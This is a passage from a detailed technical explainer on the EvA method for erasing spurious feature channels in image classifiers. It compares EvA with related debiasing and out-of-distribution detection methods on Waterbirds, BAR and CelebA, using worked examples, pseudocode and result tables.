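The proof uses a formula for the distance between two normal distributions. If their variances are equal, the distance is the difference between their means. Within a class, the core part and the spurious noise each have the same distribution in both datasets. Only the mean of the spurious feature changes, from γᵀy in training to zero at test time. The distance is therefore |g_spu γᵀy|, which does not depend on the core part.

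This theorem makes no assumption about whether the spurious or the core cue is noisier, so it is much stronger than the theorem for evidence energy. But it assumes that the two datasets differ only in the spurious feature. If the unbiased photographs also came from a different camera, for instance, activations could shift in core channels too, and consistency would penalize those channels.

Consistency also leaves out the weights of the last layer, so a channel can score badly even if the classifier does not use it. Consistency also depends on the channel's scale. Multiplying a channel's activations by ten and dividing its weights by ten would leave every prediction and every evidence energy unchanged, but the Wasserstein distance would grow tenfold.

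### Agreement between the measures on BAR

If evidence energy can substitute for consistency, the two should rank channels similarly. He and colleagues tested this on BAR, the collection of action photographs. They also tried two simpler measures that require no unbiased data. Strength is a channel's mean activation over the training images of a class, and instability is the variance of those activations. The table gives the correlation of each measure with inconsistency, which is the Wasserstein distance without the minus sign. The sign of evidence energy is also reversed, so a positive correlation means channels with larger contributions are less consistent.

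| Class | Evidence energy (sign reversed) | Strength | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Diving | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Fishing | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Racing | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Throwing | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Vaulting | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy after erasing by this measure | 73.70% | 71.81% | 64.81% |

Evidence energy has the highest correlation with inconsistency in every class. Based on the squared correlations, it accounts for 53% of the variation in inconsistency for fishing but only 12% for diving. In their main text, He and colleagues illustrate the relationship with throwing, the class with the second-highest correlation. In that class, the 10% of channels with the lowest evidence energy included 78% of those with an inconsistency between 1.0 and 1.5. The relationship is probably weaker in climbing, diving and vaulting.

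Strength does nearly as well, with correlations 0.02 to 0.11 lower. Erasing by strength also gives most of the improvement in accuracy over ordinary training, which scored 60.51%. The remaining gap of 1.89 percentage points is about six of the 327 images in each test split. He and colleagues suggest that strength works because it too indicates how much the network relies on some part of the input. Since evidence energy is roughly the weight times the strength, most of its ability to track inconsistency on BAR seems to come from the strength, with the weight adding a little.

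Scale might explain part of these correlations. A channel with activations from 0 to 10 will tend to have a higher mean than one with activations from 0 to 1, and its distribution can also shift further between datasets, whether or not the channel is spurious. Recomputing the correlations after dividing each distance by the channel's typical activation would show how much of them remains. The accuracy figures are more convincing because they measure performance on images in new settings and don't use inconsistency as the standard.

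The reference measure is rough on BAR. The dataset has no separate validation set, so He and colleagues randomly split the test images in half and compared the training images with one half. All the test images break the usual link between action and place, so they probably make spurious channels easier to detect than a balanced set would. The sample is also small. Only 42 test images show fishing, so each half has about 21 from which to estimate every channel's distribution.

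### Why detectors of unfamiliar inputs trust large contributions

Researchers in out-of-distribution detection use almost the same quantity for the opposite purpose. They try to recognise inputs that belong to none of a classifier's classes, such as a photograph of fabric shown to a bird classifier, so that the classifier can leave them unlabelled. One common approach is to accept an input as familiar if its energy is low enough.

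Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, improve this test by keeping only the largest contributions. They multiply each weight by the channel's activation, average the product over the training data, and set all but the largest entries to zero. They then compute the energy from the remaining weights. If DICE kept two of the four channels in the invented example, it would keep channels 1 and 2. EvA would erase channel 1 first. (DICE averages over all the training data and EvA only over images of the class, so their rankings can differ in practice.)

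Keeping only the large contributions helps because unfamiliar inputs tend to activate many channels that matter little for familiar ones, and these channels add noise to the logits. If their contributions are independent, removing them reduces the variance of a logit by the sum of their variances, which makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs easier to separate.

Sun and Li set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured the share of unfamiliar images that also passed. On an ImageNet classifier, DICE reduced this false positive rate from 58.41% to 34.75%, averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they also varied which contributions to keep. The false positive rate was 20.83% with the largest contributions, 62.12% with a random selection and 91.87% with the smallest.

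Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, noticed that unfamiliar inputs often produce unusually high activations in a few channels, which leads to overconfident predictions. ReAct replaces any activation above a limit c with c. The limit is the same for all channels and is higher than 90% of the activations on familiar data. On the same ImageNet test, this lowered the false positive rate from 58.41% to 31.43%. Like EvA, ReAct reduces the influence of features that drive confidence, but it targets values that are unusual for familiar data, whereas a spurious channel can be highly active on ordinary training images. ReAct also doesn't take the weights into account. With the example's channels at their mean activations, a limit of 1.8 would clip channel 3 and leave channel 1 unchanged.

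DICE and EvA can both be right because they address different changes in the data. A large average contribution identifies a feature that the network commonly uses to recognise a class. A photograph of fabric contains neither a bill nor water, and the absence of either helps to show that the photograph is unfamiliar, whichever feature is core. EvA deals with waterbirds on land, where the bill is still informative but the background is misleading. Sun and Li distinguish between detecting inputs from unknown classes and making accurate predictions within known ones.

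Trusting large contributions is risky when an unfamiliar input contains the spurious feature. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of birds on the matching background, then applied the energy test to landscapes without birds. The test accepted 59.89% of the landscapes as familiar when 50% of the training birds were on the matching background, and 74.39% when 90% were. The spurious correlation seems to make detection worse, although the results varied widely between runs and the error rate was already high when the background carried no information about the class. The networks also classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds, so water alone was enough to produce the label.

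*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison that includes ReAct. Its results give the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen familiar image as more familiar than an unfamiliar one, so 50% is chance. On Waterbirds, the energy test scored 62.0% and ReAct 72.9%. On CelebA, where the unfamiliar images showed bald men, both scored about 45%. Clipping high activations, as ReAct does, evidently gives only limited protection against a familiar but misleading feature.

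Their own method, SPROD, measures how far an image's feature vector is from the averages of several subgroups within each class, without using the logits. It scored 98.8% on Waterbirds, and a simple nearest-neighbour method scored 98.6%, so the feature vectors contained enough information to tell a bird from an empty landscape. Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same for telling waterbirds from landbirds. But SPROD scored only 61.6% on CelebA, so this information is not always so easy to recover.

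Neither study tested DICE. Because DICE keeps the largest contributions, it would probably retain a dominant water channel and classify many empty lakes as familiar. Running DICE on the landscapes with and without the channels that EvA erases would test this. If those channels are mainly responsible for recognising backgrounds, removing them should make empty landscapes easier to detect.

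## Erasing the channels and refitting the last layer

In EvA-E, He and colleagues use the evidence energy scores to build a new classifier by changing only the last layer. They take an ordinary ERM network, freeze its feature extractor and score every channel for every class. For each class, they set the weights of the lowest-scoring channels to zero. They then refit only the other weights on the original training set. The erase ratio, ε, is the fraction of channels they erase for each class. To choose it, they repeat the erasure and the refit for several candidate ratios and keep the version that scores best on validation data.

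The main experiments use ResNet-18, which is smaller than ResNet-50 and has 512 channels. With two classes, its last layer has 1,024 weights. An erase ratio of 0.3 sets 153 weights to zero for each class, leaving 718 to refit along with the two constants.

### The constrained refit

Let Φₖ be the set of channels that EvA erases for class k. The refit solves

minimise L(W, b; D) over W and b

subject to Wₖᵢ = 0 for every class k and every channel i in Φₖ

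where L is the average classification loss and D is the dataset for the refit. In EvA-E, D is the biased training set. Without the constraint, this would be last-layer retraining on the data that produced the bias, so the constraint is the only part of the refit that works against the spurious correlation. For a layer with m channels, the whole procedure is:

```
W0, b0 = last layer of the ERM network
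for each class k and channel i:
    score[k, i] = evidence energy, computed with W0 and b0
for each candidate erase ratio ε:
    W, b = W0, b0
    for each class k:
        erased[k] = the ⌊εm⌋ channels with the lowest score[k, i]
        W[k, i] = 0 for every i in erased[k]
    fit b and the other entries of W to the training set
    measure performance on the validation set
return the W, b with the best validation performance
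```

Each candidate has to start from the ERM weights. A channel erased in an earlier round has zero weight and therefore zero evidence energy, so rescoring the altered layer would usually remove that channel from the list.

The algorithm printed by He and colleagues differs from their main text in two ways. The text marks spurious channels with 1 and sets their weights to zero, but the printed refit step multiplies each weight by its mark, which erases the channels marked 0. The printed detection step also marks the channels with the highest raw scores, although a low score indicates a spurious channel. Taken literally, the algorithm keeps the fraction ε of channels with the highest scores and erases the rest. It still erases the lowest-scoring channels, as intended, but with ε = 0.1 it would remove about 90% of all channels. The pseudocode above follows the main text.

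EvA-C uses the same constraint but erases the channels with the lowest consistency and refits the rest on unbiased data. For Waterbirds and CelebA, He and colleagues draw a group-balanced sample from half of the validation set, as in DFR, and use the other half to choose the erase ratio. For BAR, they divide the held-out half of the test images again, which leaves about 160 photographs for the refit. These all show unusual scenes, so this set is not balanced either.

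With enough unbiased data, the refit would give the background little weight even without erasure. In a small set, however, a background channel can match the labels by chance. DFR's weight penalty limits this, but the small set still determines which weights go to zero. EvA-C uses consistency to choose which weights to zero before the refit, and this should take fewer images than fitting hundreds of weights together.

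### A separate list for each class

The same channel can be spurious for one class and core for another. In ImageNet, a channel that responds to people is misleading evidence for "tench" but useful evidence for "scuba diver". Erasing it for every class would help the classifier recognize tench but make it worse at recognizing scuba divers. EvA therefore makes a separate list of channels to erase for each class. He and colleagues found that the lists for any two classes had few channels in common, and that separate lists gave higher accuracy on BAR than a shared one.

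But softmax limits what this kind of erasure can achieve. In a two-class network, only the difference between a channel's two weights affects the prediction, because equal weights cancel out. Suppose a water channel has a weight of 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, a difference of 2. Erasing the channel for waterbirds sets its waterbird weight to 0, which reduces the difference to 1. The refit can then change the landbird weight to −2, which restores the difference to 2 and makes every prediction the same as before.

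The same holds for any number of classes, because adding the same constant to a channel's weight for every class doesn't change the probabilities. Erasing a channel therefore restricts which predictions the refitted layer can make only if the channel is on the lists of at least two classes.

This is a particular concern for Waterbirds, CelebA and the two-digit Colored MNIST. In a two-class network, each training step changes a channel's two weights by equal and opposite amounts, so they tend to end up with opposite signs. Because activations in a ResNet's last layer are never negative, a channel that adds to one class's logit will usually subtract from the other's, and few channels will be on both lists at low erase ratios. The lists must overlap once the ratio exceeds one half, and He and colleagues saw the worst-group accuracy of EvA-E on Waterbirds begin to fall steeply at roughly that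 ratio.

If the lists do not overlap, a refit that fully minimised the loss could reach exactly the same classifiers as unconstrained retraining on the biased data. Any improvement would then have to come from an incomplete refit or from a penalty on large weights. He and colleagues use gradient descent with a small, fixed learning rate of 0.001, which may stop well before the remaining weights have compensated. A penalty on squared weights would also double the penalty for a given difference between two weights when only one of them is free. One could test this by checking whether the gain in worst-group accuracy remains after running the refit to convergence, or after erasing each listed channel for both classes.

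### Spurious channels that survive the erasure

Even if EvA removes a channel from every class, the refit can recreate the bias with other channels. The refit minimises the same loss on the same images as ordinary training, so it gives weight to any remaining channel that predicts the label in those images.

Adding a second background channel to the earlier four-channel example shows the problem. Suppose the class is waterbirds, and channel 1 responds to open water, channel 2 to bills, and the new channel 5 to shorelines. The probability pₖ is again 0.95 for every waterbird training image.

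| Channel | Responds to | Weight | Mean activation | Evidence energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open water | 2.0 | 1.5 | −2.85 |
| 2 | Bills | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.43 |
| 3 | Feathers | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.95 |
| 5 | Shorelines | 0.4 | 1.5 | −0.57 |
| 4 | Long tails | −0.5 | 1.0 | +0.48 |

The shoreline channel has a small weight because it mostly duplicates the information in the water channel. At an erase ratio of 20%, EvA erases only channel 1. At 40% it also erases the bill channel, and it erases the shoreline channel only at 80%. Raising the ratio would therefore remove the core feature long before the second spurious one.

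For the refit at 20%, we assume that EvA has erased the water channel for both classes. To keep the arithmetic short, we ignore channels 3 and 4 and treat the other two as either on or off. The bill channel is on for 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds, since it fails to detect some bills and responds to some other shapes. The shoreline channel is on for 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds in the training set, but for half of each class in unbiased data. If the classes are equally large and the two channels vary independently within each class, logistic regression adds their log odds. The table shows the result for a waterbird on land with its bill visible.

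| Data for the refit | Evidence from the bill | Evidence from the missing shoreline | Total | Probability of "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased training set | log(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.2 | log(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.9 | −0.7 | 32% |
| Unbiased data | log(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.2 | log(0.50 / 0.50) = 0 | 2.2 | 90% |

EvA has erased the channel that contributed most to the bias, but the classifier still gets this bird wrong after a refit on the training set. Refitting on unbiased data corrects the error without any further erasure. In BAR, every training image has the typical background, so a leftover background channel could be an even better predictor than it is here.

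Real networks have hundreds of channels, so the success of erasure depends on how much information about the background the remaining channels hold together. Some of that information may be in channels that also carry core information. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) examines networks that classify skin lesions, with coloured patches in the images as the spurious feature. Some channels responded mainly to the patches, some to the lesions and some to both. Even after DFR, the patches still influenced the activation maps for some images. Erasing a mixed channel would discard evidence about the lesion, but keeping it could let the patch affect the prediction.

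### Earlier ways of suppressing dominant features

Three methods before EvA also suppress whatever a network relies on most. They do so while the feature extractor can still change, so the network can learn new features to replace the suppressed ones. This makes them more flexible than EvA, but they usually require more computation.

*Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), which mutes features during training. For each selected image, RSC computes the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the last convolutional features, which form a 7 × 7 grid of positions with 512 channels at each. It mutes the features with the largest gradients by setting them to zero, then computes the loss from the rest and updates the whole network. One version mutes positions in the grid and another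 mutes channels. The muting lasts one training step, so RSC encourages the network to use more features but doesn't permanently remove any.

In a standard ResNet, the network averages each channel over the 49 positions before the last linear layer. The gradient for channel i is then Wₖᵢ / 49 at every position, so the channel version of RSC mutes the channels with the largest weights for the class. Evidence energy also takes their activations into account. (By this calculation, all positions would tie in the other version, so the experiments presumably used a different final stage or a score that included activations.)

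RSC adds no parameters and almost no computation, but users must choose what fraction of features to mute and what fraction of images to apply it to. Huang and colleagues set both to one third for their main results. They tested RSC on PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, by training on three of the styles and testing on the fourth. Average accuracy with a ResNet-18 rose from 79.94% to 85.15%. Muting random features instead gave 81.22%, and muting the most active ones gave 82.91%, so the choice of features matters.

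However, these results don't show that the muted features were spurious. RSC also raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet from 76.13% to 77.18%, where the training and test images come from the same source. Relying on a wider range of features may help even when the dominant ones are genuine.

After ordinary training, *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) uses xGradCAM to make a heat map of how much each region of a training image contributed to the network's prediction. It blanks out the regions whose values are more than two standard deviations above the image's mean, then trains the whole network for one more pass through the masked images at a low learning rate. A higher rate or more passes made the network lose the useful features it had learned.

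MaskTune therefore adds one round of heat maps and one pass of training. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 47.2% for ERM, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used no group labels to train or choose a model. On Waterbirds, they first corrected mislabelled birds and removed images that contained birds of both classes. ERM then scored 80.8% on the worst group, and MaskTune 86.4%. Sagawa and colleagues had reported 60.0% for ERM on the original dataset, so cleaning the data may have helped more than masking it, although the two ERM networks may also have differed in other ways.

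In another experiment, they added two coloured patches to handwritten digits, each a separate spurious feature, and tested the network on images where the patches were misleading. After one round of masking and fine-tuning, accuracy was only 24.7%. A second round that kept the first masks and added new ones raised it to 97.0%. When each round started again from the unmasked images, accuracy never exceeded 31%. Masking the first patch had evidently left the network dependent on the second, and it stopped relying on them only when both were hidden at once.

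EvA could do the same by scoring the channels again after each refit and keeping the earlier erasures. In the five-channel example, the refit on biased data would make the shoreline channel contribute more than the bill channel, so EvA would erase the shoreline channel next. It is hard to know when to stop, because once no strong spurious channel remains, another round would erase a core one. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest stopping when the network can no longer fit the training data, but by then the useful features may be gone too.

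Masking and erasing also fail in different cases. If one channel responds to both the water and the bill, erasing it removes the response to both, whereas a mask can hide the water and leave the bill visible. A mask can't isolate a slight colour change that a camera adds to every pixel, but EvA could erase it if a single channel detects it.

The feature sieve, or SiFER, removes information in the early layers. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, attached a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer of a ResNet-18. Training alternates between two steps:

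1. The main network trains as usual, and the auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the intermediate features. Its gradients don't reach the main network, so it can use only features that are already there.
2. At intervals, the auxiliary network stays fixed while the layers below it change so that its predictions become uniform across the classes.

The loss for the second step is the cross-entropy between the auxiliary prediction and a probability of 1/n for each of the n classes. It is smallest when the auxiliary network can no longer distinguish the classes, which means the early layers have lost the features it was using. Later layers must then predict the label from other features. On CelebA, gender became harder to recover from the upper layers, and hair colour became easier. EvA never changes the features, so both remain as recoverable as before.

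On BAR, SiFER reached 72.08% accuracy and ERM reached 51.85% when Tiwari and Shenoy tuned both on a sample of the unusual test scenes. With validation images from the ordinary training set, the scores were 65.75% and 35.32%. SiFER has five settings to tune: the position and depth of the auxiliary network, two loss weights and the interval between forgetting steps. Each combination requires retraining the network. He and colleagues needed six days on one graphics card to try 90 combinations for SiFER, but ten minutes to try 90 candidates for EvA-E, not counting the initial ERM training.

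SiFER also relies on validation data to determine which feature to suppress. On the two-digit Colored MNIST, Tiwari and Shenoy tuned it once on images with random colours and once on images with random digits. The first network classified digits with 99.54% accuracy when colour was uninformative, and the second classified colours with 99.64% accuracy when the digit was uninformative. The method was less successful with pairs of digits and vehicle photographs, where tuning for the vehicle gave 62.37% accuracy, compared with 58.14% for ERM. Tiwari and Shenoy caution that a simple feature is sometimes the best predictor, so they set the strength of the sieve by validation error instead of assuming that whatever the auxiliary network finds is spurious.

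## What the erasure experiments found

He and colleagues compared EvA with six other methods, including SiFER and DFR, on ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet. They report the scores below as percentages averaged over ten runs. For CelebA, unbiased accuracy is the average over the four groups, and conflicting accuracy covers only the bias-conflicting images (blond men and non-blond women).

| Method | Trains on extra data | Waterbirds, worst group | BAR | CelebA, unbiased | CelebA, conflicting |
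|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 63.74 | 60.51 | 70.25 | 52.52 |
| SiFER | No | 77.22 | 72.08 | 89.00 | 88.04 |
| EvA-E | No | 81.31 | 73.70 | 90.51 | 88.74 |
| DFR | Yes | 83.32 | 83.23 | 90.89 | 90.11 |
| EvA-C | Yes | 86.70 | 89.43 | 91.32 | 90.39 |

EvA-E had the highest scores among the methods that trained only on biased data. It still depended on group labels for Waterbirds, because He and colleagues chose the erase ratio using worst-group accuracy on validation images.

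EvA-E's improvement over ERM was 90% of DFR's on Waterbirds and 98% on CelebA (unbiased accuracy), but only 58% on BAR. Waterbirds and CelebA have some bias-conflicting training images, while BAR has none. This is a likely reason for the gap, because such images make the refit less likely to rely on leftover spurious channels.

The abstract's "6.2% relative gain" on BAR (EvA-C over DFR) and 4.1% gain on Waterbirds (EvA-E over SiFER) are differences in percentage points. The relative gains would be 7.4% and 5.3%.

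EvA-E's lead over SiFER is much less certain on BAR than on Waterbirds. It is 1.62 points, or about five of the 327 test images. A fixed classifier's accuracy would typically vary by about 1.7 points from one random half of BAR's test images to another. The SiFER score is identical to the one Tiwari and Shenoy published, so He and colleagues probably copied it. Tiwari and Shenoy's ERM network scored 51.85%, compared with 60.51% for the ERM network in the table. SiFER therefore improved on its own baseline by 20 points and EvA-E by 13. A fair comparison would start both methods from the same network.

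EvA-E also raised average accuracy on Waterbirds from ERM's 94.10% to 96.95%, while DFR and EvA-C lowered it to 91.70% and 92.48%. EvA-E's gain is surprising because relying less on the background usually lowers average accuracy somewhat. However, the ERM average had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so a few poorly trained networks may have lowered it. With ResNet-50, EvA-E averaged 92.5%, below the 97.3% and 98.1% that other researchers reported for ERM.

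### Results by class on BAR

EvA-C's largest gain over DFR was on BAR, for which He and colleagues also give the accuracy for each action. The last row of the table gives the average of these accuracies, weighted by the number of test images.

| Class | Test images before splitting | DFR | EvA-C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 105 | 92.08% | 90.47% | −1.61 |
| Diving | 159 | 93.55% | 94.78% | +1.23 |
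| Fishing | 42 | 70.39% | 77.41% | +7.02 |
| Racing | 132 | 92.97% | 97.19% | +4.22 |
| Throwing | 85 | 67.92% | 84.43% | +16.51 |
| Vaulting | 131 | 91.33% | 92.72% | +1.39 |
| Average over classes | | 84.70% | 89.50% | +4.80 |
| Average over images | 654 | 87.9% | 91.7% | +3.8 |

EvA-C does better than DFR in five of the six classes, but the size of its advantage depends on the figures used. The gap between their class averages is smaller here than the 6.2 points in the main comparison, mostly because DFR scores 84.70% instead of 83.23%. Counting every image equally reduces the gap to 3.8 points.

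Most of the gain comes from throwing and fishing, the classes with the fewest test images. He and colleagues observe that debiasing methods often do worse on classes with few examples. Throwing has more training images than vaulting (317 compared with 279), but the refit uses only about a quarter of the test images, which leaves roughly 21 of throwing and 10 of fishing. EvA-C fits fewer weights than DFR, so its advantage should be greatest when examples are this scarce.

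### Choosing between colour and digit

He and colleagues used the two-digit Colored MNIST to test whether EvA can control which feature a network uses. They set the target feature by labelling the validation images by digit in one version of the test and by colour in the other. They then scored the network's predictions against both the digit and the colour, using test images in which the two were evenly mixed. A network that uses only one feature should score near 100% on that feature and near 50% on the other.

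| Target | Method | Digit accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | ERM | 56.03% | 92.11% |
| Digit | EvA | 97.32% | 51.45% |
| Colour | ERM | 51.66% | 97.78% |
| Colour | EvA | 52.34% | 98.74% |

(The caption in the paper gives EvA's digit accuracy as 97.78%, which is ERM's colour accuracy in the table.)

With the digit as the target, EvA switched the network from mostly predicting the colour to almost always predicting the digit when the two conflict. On those images, ERM identified the digit about 14% of the time and EvA about 96%. We can calculate these figures from the two accuracies in each row. A prediction is correct for both digit and colour or for neither when they match, and for exactly one when they conflict, so the two accuracies add up to 50% plus the accuracy on matching images.

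By the same calculation, EvA's two accuracies in the last row are inconsistent. They add up to 151.08%, but the maximum on an evenly mixed test set is 150%, so they must come from different test images or contain a mistake. This matters little for the conclusion, because ordinary training already produced a colour classifier.

He and colleagues don't specify which form of EvA produced the digit result, and how much that result supports evidence energy depends on which one it was. EvA-E would rank a given network's channels in the same order for both targets, because the training images and labels are the same. Only the erase ratio could differ. If EvA-E produced the digit accuracy of 97.32%, that would mean the channels with the lowest evidence energy were mostly colour channels.

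EvA-C's task is easier because it refits the last layer on images with mixed colours and digit labels. In another experiment on this dataset, EvA-E levelled off at 93.1% while EvA-C reached 98.9%, so the 97.32% may well come from EvA-C.

### Larger networks

He and colleagues also tested EvA-E with ResNet-50 against two methods that retrain the whole network. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary classifier, then trains again with extra weight on the images the first classifier got wrong. DivDis uses unlabelled test data to learn several different classifiers, then selects the most robust one. The table shows worst-group accuracy, which was also used to choose the settings.

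| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.0% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 55.0% |
| EvA-E | 86.6% | 82.7% |

EvA-E is roughly level with JTT, so its main advantage here is that it needs less computation. DFR's published scores with ResNet-50 are about six points higher on both datasets, at 92.9% and 88.3%, but it trains on group-labelled images. *SAGE* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds for DISC, about two points higher than EvA-E, even though DISC uses no group labels in training or validation and EvA-E used them for tuning.

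Only one test used a different type of network, the vision transformer ViT-B. Its data came from ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes that researchers use to study how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. EvA-E raised accuracy from 87.9% to 88.7%, while applying DFR to the original, biased data lowered it to 87.1%.

DFR needs unbiased data, so this result is weak evidence of how well DFR works as intended. But it is a useful control because it shows the effect of refitting the last layer without first erasing any channels. Refitting alone seems to have hurt accuracy, and erasing channels seems to have helped. The effects are small, though, and He and colleagues don't report the variation between runs. They also don't report accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds, so the improvement might not come from weaker reliance on the background.

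### Separate lists and the erase ratio

Separate lists for each class had little overlap and consistently gave higher accuracy on BAR than a shared list. If two lists each contained a random 10% of the channels, about 10% of the channels on one would also be on the other by chance.

He and colleagues take this as evidence that each class has its own spurious features. The higher accuracy supports this interpretation, but the small overlap adds little, because a network that recognised climbing by a climber's posture and racing by the shape of a car would also use different channels for the two classes.

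The researchers also varied the erase ratio on Waterbirds. As the ratio increased, worst-group accuracy rose gradually, then fell steeply past about 50% for EvA-E and 60% for EvA-C. They attribute the drop to higher ratios removing core features.

EvA-E's steep fall may have a more specific cause. The refit can still use a channel that is on only one class's list, but above 50% the two lists must overlap, and the network loses the shared channels completely. The first channels lost this way have weights near zero, which puts them in the middle of both rankings. If losing them causes the fall, the refitted classifier must have depended on channels that the original network barely used. This would fit EvA's premise that the features contain core evidence but give it too little weight.

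EvA-C's lists probably overlap much more. A channel that responds to water becomes less active for waterbirds and more active for landbirds when the backgrounds are balanced, so it's inconsistent for both classes. EvA-C may therefore remove many channels completely at ratios well below 50%. Since accuracy didn't collapse until about 60%, the remaining channels must have held enough information to classify the birds.

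These experiments don't include a control that erases random channels. On BAR, even erasing by instability, which was only weakly correlated with inconsistency, achieved about a third of EvA-E's gain. Part of the improvement may therefore come from refitting the layer, or from trying many erase ratios and keeping the one that works best on unusual scenes. Erasing random channels at the same ratios would measure the size of that part.

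### What saliency maps can show

To see what individual channels respond to, He and colleagues made saliency maps with Integrated Gradients. This method starts from a baseline, such as a black image, and changes it in small steps into the photograph. At each step, it measures how sensitive the channel's activation is to every pixel. A pixel's contribution is the activation's average sensitivity to that pixel, multiplied by the pixel's total change. The contributions add up to the difference in activation between the photograph and the baseline.

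The EvA paper shows maps of two channels for one photograph of a climber. The channel with higher evidence energy and consistency, which EvA would keep, responds mainly to the person's body, while the lower-scoring channel responds mainly to the background. This confirms that EvA can find a background channel, but two channels are too few to show how often it does so or how many body channels it also erases. The maps also show only where a channel responds, not what it detects there. A response on the rock face could come from the texture of the rock or from the holds the climber is using.

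A channel that responds mostly to the background in one photograph may also carry core information. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this mixing on Dominoes, the dataset of paired objects and digits. They replaced either the object or the digit with one from another image and recorded how much each channel changed. A channel's core share is the change from replacing the object divided by the sum of the two changes, so a channel that responds only to objects would have a core share of 100%.

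In a network trained by ERM on the biased data, many of the 512 channels had a core share of around 50%. The individual positions in a channel's grid often had core shares close to 0% or 100%. The network averages over these positions before the last layer, so that layer can't keep a channel's response to the object and discard its response to the digit.

Chew and Wang also calculated the core share for the final predictions. It was 69.9% for ERM and 81.6% for DFR, compared with 95.6% for a network trained without the spurious correlation. They then replaced the averaging step with an attention module that learns which positions to emphasise. After training on balanced data, this version reached a core share of 95.2%.

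They didn't test EvA, but it works on the same averaged channels as DFR and would face the same problem. The problem may be more or less severe in ordinary photographs, where the object and the background don't occupy separate halves of the image. Measuring the core share of the channels that EvA erases and keeps would be much more informative than a few saliency maps.

### The cost of trying different settings

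He and colleagues claim that EvA needs six orders of magnitude less computation than methods that retrain the whole network, with about 10³ operations for EvA and at least 10⁹ for the others. These figures are for processing one image once. With two classes, the last layer of a ResNet-18 has 1,024 weights, while a pass through the whole network takes more than a billion operations.

The reported timings show a smaller difference. Ten minutes for 90 erase ratios is about 7 seconds each, and six days for 90 SiFER settings is 96 minutes each. EvA-E was therefore still about 860 times faster, or roughly three orders of magnitude.

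The operation count leaves out two necessary steps: training the original network and running every image through it to obtain the activations. To see how much they matter, suppose we train a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds for 100 passes through its 4,795 images and try 90 settings. He and colleagues count 4 × 10⁹ operations per image for the whole network and 8 × 10³ for the last layer. For simplicity, we ignore the extra operations needed to compute gradients.

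| What the EvA total includes | Operations for EvA | Advantage over 90 full trainings |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting the last layer | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 500,000 times |
| Refitting and computing the activations once | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 9,000 times |
| Refitting, activations and original training | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 90 times |

The total saving is a factor roughly equal to the number of settings, because EvA trains the network once while the other method trains it 90 times. EvA is designed for people who already have a trained network, and they can ignore the last row.

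The comparison also understates the advantage of EvA having a single main setting, the erase ratio. Testing 90 values covers its range finely, while 90 combinations of SiFER's five settings allow only two or three values for each. Like EvA, DFR refits only the last layer, and He and colleagues list the same compute for both, about 10³ operations. EvA therefore needs less compute than methods such as SiFER and JTT, but not less than DFR.

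### Independent replications

As of October 2026, it seems that no one has published an independent replication of EvA or used it as a baseline in a later paper. All the evidence for its accuracy comes from experiments by He and colleagues. This makes the inconsistencies between their tables harder to resolve, and it is unclear how much the results depend on their ERM networks and refitting method.

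Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared group DRO, DFR and three methods that use explanations of a network's predictions. They made the data scarce and kept the spurious correlation in the validation set. The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds altered images to the training set to break the spurious correlation. The study didn't include EvA, although it would have been a good candidate because its refit doesn't need group labels.

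Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, reran DFR, NeuronTune and another last-layer method, AFR, with and without whitening. Whitening transforms the feature vectors so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It requires no group labels and can improve robustness when added to existing methods.

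Whitening helps because a penalty on squared weights favours features that vary a lot. A direction with a variance of 0.25 needs a weight four times as large as a direction with a variance of 4 to have the same typical effect on the logit, so its penalty is 16 times as large. If the background causes more variation than the bird, the penalty makes the classifier rely more on the background. Holstege and colleagues show that the same preference can arise without an explicit penalty when gradient descent fits data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly.

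EvA's refit could have this problem too, since it also trains a linear layer by gradient descent and leaves the scale of the remaining channels unchanged. Whitening would therefore be a simple baseline to compare with EvA-E. If refitting on whitened features without erasing anything gave a similar improvement, there would be less reason to think EvA-E works by identifying spurious channels.

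## When high confidence is genuine evidence

Evidence energy measures how much a channel adds to confidence. Whether the channel is spurious depends on how its feature behaves outside the training data.

### One training set, two outcomes

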